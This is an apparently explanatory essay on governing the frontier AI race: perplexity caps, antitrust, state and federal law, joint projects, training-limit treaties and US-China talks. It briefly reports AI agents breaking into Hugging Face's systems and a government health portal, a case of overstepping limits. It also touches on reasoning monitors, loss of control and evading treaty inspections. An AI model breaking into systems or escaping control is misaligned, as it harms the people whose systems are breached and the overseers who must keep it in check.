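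In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose limiting how much smarter than people AI may become. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve, but at each threshold a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. Models have become harder to monitor as they have improved, so the first threshold should test whether people can still monitor them.

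Altman and Brockman also complain that OpenAI makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing have the same difficulty when they can't see each other's progress. But Altman and Brockman don't say who would enforce the limits. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*.

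### Perplexity as a measure

Any such limit needs a number that companies can compare. OpenAI favours perplexity, used alongside other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for this in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November.

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity measures how much probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next in text it had not seen during training. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*. Lower is better, and a model that gave each of those tokens a probability of 1 would score 0.

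The scores below are Pachocki's, for OpenAI's models. The middle column converts each score into the probability the model typically gave the correct token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What appeared at about this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
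| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 (not yet reached) | 50–51% | Unknown |

Small changes in the score have come with large changes in ability. Pachocki expects more such changes in ability when models reach 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete safety milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning. He also thinks AI could produce a rush of discoveries about pre-training as soon as 2027, faster than safety researchers could respond.

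Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses of perplexity as a measure. Companies test on different text and train on different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable. OpenAI calculates its published scores with internal code that outsiders can't use to check them. Perplexity also doesn't correspond to any task people care about.

The third weakness is more serious for a limit. Perplexity tracks pre-training and misses later improvements, including step-by-step reasoning. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have let OpenAI make nearly all the progress of those years, including inventing reasoning models.

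Finally, some text is unpredictable, so the score can only fall so far, and nobody knows how far. If the floor were 0.6, a fall from 0.8 to 0.75 would remove a quarter of the avoidable error, and a fall from 0.7 to 0.65 would remove half. Equal drops in the score could then bring increasingly large gains in ability.

Companies usually want to look good on tests, but a cap would give a company near the limit a reason to look worse. It could test its model on harder text or change how the text is divided into tokens. An embedded evaluator could reduce this problem by running every company's model on the same secret text.

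Even with honest scores, perplexity would only partly solve the problem Barrett and Dannenberg found in their threshold experiments, where cooperation collapsed when players didn't know where the danger began. Companies could agree on a score at which to stop, but nobody can say which score is dangerous. Pachocki accepts that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which level. He has not named a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. He also left open what the safety milestone would be and who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*, which cites Reuters.

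Perplexity still has an advantage over the measure in current American bills, which apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers keep getting more from the same amount of computing, and a count of operations doesn't measure those gains. Perplexity does measure the ones that come from better pre-training.

### What competition law allows

American companies that agreed to respect such a limit might be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal regardless of their effects. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

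Felstead considers a joint pause one of the hard cases. Companies would tell each other when a model failed a safety test, and all of them would stop until someone had dealt with the danger. That might be the most useful agreement they could make, but a court could see it as competitors agreeing to produce less, which is a classic antitrust violation. The assist clause carries a similar risk. OpenAI could lawfully decide by itself to stop competing, but helping a rival requires the rival's consent, which makes it an agreement.

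The suspicion is reasonable, because in the worked example of pacing, slowing down together raised profits as well as safety. A court would have to decide whether the companies were after profits or safety.

Other forms of cooperation are easier to defend because the companies still compete to sell their products. They can test each other's models, report accidents and near misses to each other, share alignment methods and write common technical standards. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but they used only models that were already public. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may be the reason. He thinks legal uncertainty can deter companies even from collaborations that a court would probably allow.

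A company that acts alone avoids most of these legal problems. Anthropic could delay its pre-training and OpenAI could publish its perplexity scores without anyone's permission. Firms that watch each other and slow down independently, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, might not need an agreement either. But chief executives who publicly offer to slow down if their rivals do are closer to making one, and their lawyers will probably advise them to say less publicly.

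The government could reduce the risk by protecting safety research in new guidelines on collaboration between competitors, as Felstead suggests. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew the previous guidelines in December 2024. A company can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance.

Congress could go further by amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint research by the rule of reason. The act also limits damages, so customers who proved that an illegal agreement had cost them $1 billion could recover only that amount from a protected joint venture, instead of the usual $3 billion. The act excludes agreements to restrict output, so Felstead proposes a narrow exception for temporary, reviewable pauses in response to a specific danger. Another model is a 2015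 cybersecurity law that exempts companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyber threats.

A law would impose Amodei's waiting period, so the companies would not need to agree with each other. Pachocki proposes common limits as an industry standard, which would require the companies to agree unless a government adopted the limits.

### Pledges, disclosure and the power to stop a model

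In September 2026 Altman, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House accord with President Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and largely about having internal and external auditors assess safety. The accord brought the main American rivals into one agreement, which no company's example had done, but a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. Amodei welcomed the accord but warned, according to InfoCom, that a single company breaking its voluntary promises would be enough to endanger the public, which is another instance of the weakest-link problem.

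Existing laws go further than the accord, to very different degrees.

| Measure | What developers must do | Consequence of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Have auditors assess safety | None in law |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | Fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
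| European Union's AI Act | Assess and reduce the risks of the most capable general-purpose models, and report serious incidents | Fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover; the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million every 26 minutes, so a single Californian fine would hardly affect its decision to race. The maximum European fine would be $600 million. The state laws work mainly by informing people who can apply pressure in other ways, such as customers, journalists, staff and legislators. They also ensure that companies have the same basic information about each other, which they could not safely arrange by private agreement.

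Europe's power to order a model withdrawn is the only power in the table that could stop a careless developer from selling. It also applies to American and Chinese companies that want European customers. But a developer could leave Europe and keep selling elsewhere, and a withdrawal order does little to stop people from using an open-weight model they have already downloaded.

American states have tried to do more, with mixed results. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent, but in February 2026 the White House told the state's Senate leader that the bill was "unfixable". The bill later died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, after lawsuits from xAI and the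 Justice Department. Connecticut passed a broad AI law over the industry's objections.

A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the FTC has proposed a policy under which federal rules would override some of them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that only Congress can override state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

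### Congress in December 2026

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. The House bill furthest along is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and addresses risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The original version would have barred states from adding their own duties in those areas. An earlier bipartisan draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and 203 state legislators signed a letter opposing that.

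On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new version that would leave stricter state laws in force. She has not published the full text (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte has not accepted the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

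Whether federal law sets a minimum or a maximum standard matters for coordination. A maximum would give companies one set of rules, but it could limit those rules to what the most reluctant members of Congress would accept. With a minimum, one large state can raise the standard for any company that wants to do business there. Amodei favours a minimum, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they comply with the new rules.

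A bill from Bernie Sanders in the Senate and Greg Casar in the House would go much further. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until Congress passed comprehensive regulation. Other proposals would require continuous independent evaluation or a working "kill switch". AP reports no consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law.

Democrats take control of both chambers in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even a united party would need four Republicans. Trump has opposed anything that might hold the industry back, and overriding a veto would take two thirds of each chamber, including 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives. But some Republicans have helped introduce proposals for slowing AI development, and 64 per cent of Americans told an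 AP-NORC poll in September that AI was developing too fast.

### Objections to binding rules

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, calls federal testing a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicts in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) that models would wait in line for approval, China would win and the largest companies would gain control of the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, similarly argues in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and shut others out.

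The FRONTIER Act's threshold would exempt a small company that never trains a model with 10²⁶ operations. But as computing gets cheaper, more companies will reach the threshold. Congress could raise it, but by then better methods would let developers build more dangerous models below the old threshold.

Large companies can also protect themselves by asking for a weak law. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI says in Common Dreams that Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. It would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic danger. Bullock suggests that someone write the strong bill Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic supports it. That would test the company's influence on the law more fairly than its essays or its critics' suspicions do.

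Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the winning company design the remedy. A uniform delay would tend to keep the leader in front. This is a good reason for elected governments to decide how long a delay lasts, though it doesn't make a delay wrong.

Others doubt that governments could regulate AI companies effectively. Le Pogam calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, object that nobody knows how to predict reliably which models will be dangerous, so official approval might only shield companies from blame. Mowshowitz supports risk reports and audits but can't see how to keep an unwilling company from gaming the requirements.

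These doubts apply most to rules that require an official to declare a model safe. Enforcing a waiting period takes less judgement, because an evaluator with access to a company's systems can check whether a new model is working on its successor. The example of the nuclear operators' inspectors also shows that an industry can supply expertise its regulator lacks, as long as the regulator can act on their findings.

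Open-weight models are harder to fit into these plans. In 2023 OpenAI wanted to exempt companies and open-source projects below a significant capability threshold from licences and audits. That exemption would protect open-weight models only for a while, since the best of them trail closed models by months. Once they reached the threshold, their developers would have to show that their safeguards worked, which would be hard when any user can remove them. A strict limit might therefore amount to a ban on releasing the strongest open models, which would hurt the researchers and small businesses that depend on them. Exempting those models, however, would let anyone use them without safeguards.

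Delay also has downsides. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

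As a rough comparison, suppose that more advanced AI would save a million lives a year once it arrived. Each month of delay would then mean about 83,000 more deaths. If a catastrophe would kill a billion people, a month's delay would save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than about one in 12,000. Someone who takes the danger seriously will think a delay could easily do that, but safety researchers would still have to make progress during that month.

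The loss also depends on what a rule delays. Under Amodei's fourth principle, a company could sell a new model to hospitals and laboratories during the 60 to 90 days, but could not use it to develop its successors. A limit on training, like the ones OpenAI proposes, would delay the medical uses as well.

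## Joint government projects and agreements between states

A country's limit on training binds only the developers its government can reach. An American law could slow OpenAI and Anthropic while leaving Z.ai free to continue, so slowing every frontier developer would require governments to cooperate.

### What a government can do that a company can't

A careful company can only hope that its domestic rivals will copy it, but a government can order them to, and it can also license them, merge them or take them over. In 1946, for example, Congress made the US government the sole owner of fissile material, which ruled out a private American bomb project.

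A government can also cut off what foreign rivals need. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. If American AI companies had agreed to deny chips to a competitor, they would probably have faced an antitrust case.

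Governments can also bargain over several subjects at once, while an AI company has little to offer a foreign competitor except its technology. When Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to hold talks on AI, they also agreed on tariff cuts covering $30 billion of goods in each direction.

Governments want military power, which gives them a reason to hurry that most companies lack. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". No regulator has authority over the United States and China, so they have to keep each other in check, much like the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, though both countries also have nuclear weapons.

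The main proposals for using these powers differ in who takes part and in what happens to those who refuse.

| Design | Members | Control | Enforcement | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One national or Western project | One country, perhaps with allies | The host government | A ban on rival projects at home, chip limits abroad | A few people gain too much power, or China speeds up |
| International laboratory like CERN | Any willing states | Member states, with equal votes | None over outsiders | Companies carry on without it |
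| International consortium like Intelsat | The United States and partners | Members, with votes weighted by their stake | Outsiders lose access to chips and services | Excluded states build their own |
| Treaty limiting training | The United States, China and as many others as possible | A joint inspectorate | Inspections, sanctions and, as a last resort, disabling hardware | Hidden training, or better methods that stay under the limit |
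| Threat of sabotage | None, since each power acts alone | Nobody | Cyberattacks, then strikes on data centres | A project that nobody notices, or a war |

### One project or several

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that in 2024 a commission set up by Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined the idea in Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They assumed that merging Western AGI projects into one would probably need heavy US government involvement.

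A merger would end the race between the companies that joined it and leave fewer chances for an accident. If five projects each had an independent 5 per cent chance of losing control of a dangerous system, the chance that at least one would do so is about 23 per cent. Merging them into a single project with the same 5 per cent risk would lower the total risk by about 18 percentage points. However, if all five used similar methods and would fail for the same reason, the merger would remove almost none of the risk.

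Hadshar and Davidson add that thieves would have fewer places to attack, though the one remaining target would be worth more to them. Merging could also let three equal companies pool their chips and triple the computing power behind their largest training run. If developers normally quadruple that power each year, the merger would put them nine or ten months ahead of schedule. They could spend those months on safety or reach dangerous capabilities sooner.

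China's response is hard to predict. Faced with a wide American lead, it might decide that racing was pointless, or it might put more money into its own programme. It could also merge its companies, which would cancel the gain from pooling. Bureaucracy and the loss of competition could slow the American project, which people who want AI to arrive later might see as an advantage.

The strongest objection to a single project is that it concentrates power. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse an order or leak a document. AI systems that could do those jobs would remove much of that restraint, and whoever controlled the only advanced systems could use them against opponents at home. With several developers, a court or legislature could hire one company to examine another's model for hidden loyalties. Dissatisfied staff could also move to another developer,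 and other companies would not automatically repeat one company's mistaken judgement about safety.

Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising would be harmful overall because of this danger, but considers the question very unclear. In the example of the five projects, a merger that cut the risk of an accident by 18 percentage points would still do more harm than good if it raised the chance of an equally terrible seizure of power by more than that. Nobody has good estimates of either change. The note recommends work that would make one project or several go better, rather than a campaign for centralisation.

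A government could also choose a design between the two, allowing only one project to do the largest pre-training runs and letting private companies adapt the resulting model and compete to sell it. The government would bar the project from selling its own services, charging monopoly prices or lobbying politicians. If the government could enforce those limits, this would end the race to build larger models without giving one organisation control over all their uses. Uniform national rules for several companies would also remove much of the reason for domestic racing, while concentrating power less.

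### Sharing the project among countries

An international project would spread control over several governments. The usual model is CERN, the European physics laboratory that twelve states founded in 1954 to build machines too expensive for most of them to build alone. Each member has one vote, and CERN's founding convention excludes military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. Publication works well for particle physics, but in frontier AI it would give every advance to developers outside the project. CERN also had no private competitors to restrain. An international AI laboratory would have them, and if it operated alongside them without restraining them, it would only add another developer.

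Forethought's later work considers a different precedent, the satellite consortium Intelsat. In an interview for Forethought, Hadshar describes this model as treating AGI like commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon or a science project. When Intelsat began in 1964, members invested according to their expected use of the satellites and voted in proportion to their investment, so the United States held a majority. An American government would be more likely to accept that arrangement than a laboratory where small states had an equal vote.

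Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty in plain English, although its author considers the specifics almost certainly wrong. The draft is still useful because it raises questions that a slogan like "CERN for AI" leaves out, such as who may join and how their votes count.

Membership in a joint project would matter more for AI than it did for satellites. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government after a large enough burst of AI self-improvement. It also considers that competitors might soon catch up, in which case little would change. But a country left out of the project would have to plan for the first possibility. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and helped found a rival satellite network in 1971, which did no harm. If China responded to an American-led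 AI consortium by founding a rival project, the result would be the race that the consortium was meant to prevent.

### A treaty that limits training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anybody builds it with current methods, wants governments to stop the race. In November 2025 it published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a hundredth of the threshold in current American bills, and require monitoring of runs above 10²². Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a facility that inspectors could monitor.

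The table estimates how visible such runs would be. It assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 achieves in training, and uses 1.4 kilowatts including cooling.

| Operations in the run | Chips needed to finish in 90 days | Power | American homes using the same power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 megawatts | 37,000 |
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 450 kilowatts | 375 |
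| 10²² | 3 | 4.5 kilowatts | 4 |

Satellites and electricity records could reveal a site that runs 32,000 chips. A site with 320 could fit in the basement of an office building, so enforcing a limit at MIRI's level depends on knowing where the chips are. Sixteen chips would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, which is why the draft can leave very small clusters alone.

A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could therefore record each new chip at the factory, follow it to a registered data centre and count the chips again on visits. They could also check how a site connects its chips, because training one large model requires very fast links between them.

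Knowing what the chips are doing is harder. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that developers save snapshots of a model during training. Inspectors could then repeat a randomly chosen stretch of the run, starting from one snapshot, and check whether it produced the next. This would confirm that a declared run took place as described, but inspectors would have no snapshots to check from an undeclared run on unregistered chips.

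Inspectors would also miss progress that needs no large training run. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given capability every eight months. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would then take 10²⁴ in about four and a half years, and a developer could train it within MIRI's limit. The draft therefore also restricts research into better methods. Research is harder to check than chips, which inspectors can count, because an idea can stay in a researcher's head or in a short file. A limit on training also wouldn't affect existing models, which their owners could copy, improve with further training or lose to thieves.

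Inspections can also reveal too much, as the Soviet Union feared they would under the Baruch Plan. An inspector who can confirm what model a data centre is training might also learn how to train it, or how to target the site with a missile. Inspectors would need to see enough to detect a violation without learning the training methods, and no two rival states have yet tried this with frontier AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that advanced AI might help to monitor arms control agreements, though both governments would first have to trust the monitoring system.

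### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, describe how states could restrain an AI race without trusting each other. They argue that a great power would try to stop any rival that approached superintelligence. It would spy on the project, then sabotage it, perhaps by secretly degrading a training run, and if that failed it might bomb the data centres. Knowing this, neither side would try for sole control. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

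Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project is a less reliable deterrent than threatening nuclear retaliation. A government can see a nuclear missile coming and knows roughly what will happen if it lands, but it might not notice a decisive AI training run, and it could easily mistake an ordinary one for an attempt at dominance. A sabotaged company can also resume from a saved copy of its model, so an attack may delay it by only a few weeks. A single national project in one place would be the easiest target. The threat of sabotage also encourages each side to hide its projects, spread them over more sites or build them underground, which would make any later treaty harder to verify.

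*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that either power would be unlikely to attack a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looked harmless. Policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction have little reason to start a war over it, so their threats of sabotage are not credible. If they took superintelligence seriously enough to make those threats credible, they would also be more willing to carry them out. The paper compares this with the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States risked nuclear war to keep a rival from gaining an advantage.

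Sabotage might still delay a rival's project in an emergency, and fear of it might make some governments more willing to negotiate. But as a standing policy, sabotage would require each side to judge its rival's secret progress correctly every time.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Actual diplomacy has been more modest than these designs. After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two announcements, in which the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and the Chinese government keeps "AI".

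The White House gave no date for opening the channel. It also left open which incidents would justify using it and what each side would have to tell the other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face's computers, and Australia said that one had breached a government health data portal.

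Triolo adds that each government would first need a system for making its own companies report serious incidents. The hotline therefore depends partly on the domestic laws described earlier, because the US government cannot warn China about an accident that a company has not reported. American states have begun to require incident reports, but Congress has not.

On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would help both sides without requiring either to slow down. A shared test could later become the basis for a shared limit, since governments can't agree to stop at a given level of danger if they measure it differently.

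Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American chip rule took effect. Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. According to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said only that the countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control.

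In a narrower precedent, Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports. Bessent's version would extend the principle to other major operations, but neither government has explained what counts as major or how anyone would check. A commander who approves a machine's list of a thousand targets in one minute is at least formally involved in the decision. An inspector could not tell by looking at a drone whether its software would wait for an order.

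Trump's position is unclear. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which Trump said that he and Xi both wanted AI regulation, but VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. By early December the two governments had a dialogue, a planned hotline and an understanding that one side had described on television, but they had not announced any limit on training or any right to inspect each other's data centres.

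Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the United States and China would allow. He said the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still thought talking could help each government understand the risks.

Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where Britain would take over the group's presidency. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 to adopt a pact on common AI safety standards at its summit in Manchester in November 2027. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, relaying a Politico report, says that few people know what form the pact would take and that it would need American and Chinese approval. Smaller countries could agree on standards among themselves, much as the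 European Union has, but most frontier developers are outside their jurisdiction.

### Whether the lead over China must be kept

Amodei wants democracies to stay ahead while they slow down. He would restrict China's access to chips to give democracies room for caution until they reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. Bessent also supports keeping the lead, which he calls the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that attackers already use.

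If China were seven months behind and kept its present speed while every American company slowed to half speed, China would catch up in 14 months. If chip restrictions lengthened the lead to nine months, catching up would take 18 months. It would take longer if Chinese developers depend on copying American models, because slower American progress would give them less to copy. Even so, the lead could allow only a temporary slowdown, and a permanent one would need China's agreement.

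Arbel and Tokson argue that AI competition has no finish line, unlike the space race, which ended when astronauts walked on the Moon. One side could win only by conquering its rival or destroying the rival's ability to do AI research. They also argue that knowledge leaks, citing Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Faster progress by the leader may therefore speed up its competitors too. They acknowledge that the West has kept its lead in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print advanced chips, but attribute this to factories and practical know-how that are harder to copy than software.

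Recursive self-improvement is the difficult case for their argument. They expect diminishing returns, and say that unless self-improvement brings exponential growth, competitors who start the process later would soon catch up. But the same lag can matter far more when progress is faster. If capability, on some useful scale, doubles every year, a country seven months behind has two thirds of the leader's capability. If it doubles every month, the same country has less than a hundredth. A lead that means little at today's speed could become decisive for a while, even if the rival reached the same point seven months later.

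This possibility supports Amodei's concern about who reaches powerful AI first, but it also makes racing more dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that by racing, the United States risks being overtaken, going to war and losing control of the AI it builds. Both sides would face the risk of losing control, whichever of them won. Fear of a sudden breakthrough could also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. The paper shares two of its three authors with *Against racing to AGI*, so the two should count as one line of argument.

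According to the paper, China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. If that is right, American talk of winning could provoke China into racing, as Arbel and Tokson warn, because each side treats the other's investment as proof of hostile intent. Fear of a German bomb persisted in the Manhattan Project long after the facts had stopped supporting it. But the Americans also underestimated the Soviet Union, and a government planning a secret programme would try to look uninterested. Better intelligence on what China is building would be valuable under any of these policies.

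The two camps partly agree, since Amodei wants to slow frontier AI development and Arbel and Tokson think an American lead is worth having. But Arbel and Tokson would weigh that lead against safety like any other economic benefit, while Amodei regards losing it to an authoritarian state as a catastrophe in itself. Someone who shares his fear can still reject the deregulation that American politicians defend as a way to beat China, because an unsafe system would not protect the United States.

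The dispute affects negotiations most directly through chip controls. These slow China's developers and give Washington something to trade, but Asia Times (2026) reports a consensus among Chinese commentators that further curbs will only push the country toward self-sufficiency. Bessent says China has ordered few of the H200 chips it is allowed to buy because it is building its own supply, although he thinks it is many years behind. If China succeeds, anyone enforcing a treaty would have to count chips from factories that no outsider has seen. Washington could instead offer better chips in exchange for inspections of the data centres that use them. It would give up part of its lead, and China would have to let foreigners see how it used the chips, including what it was training.
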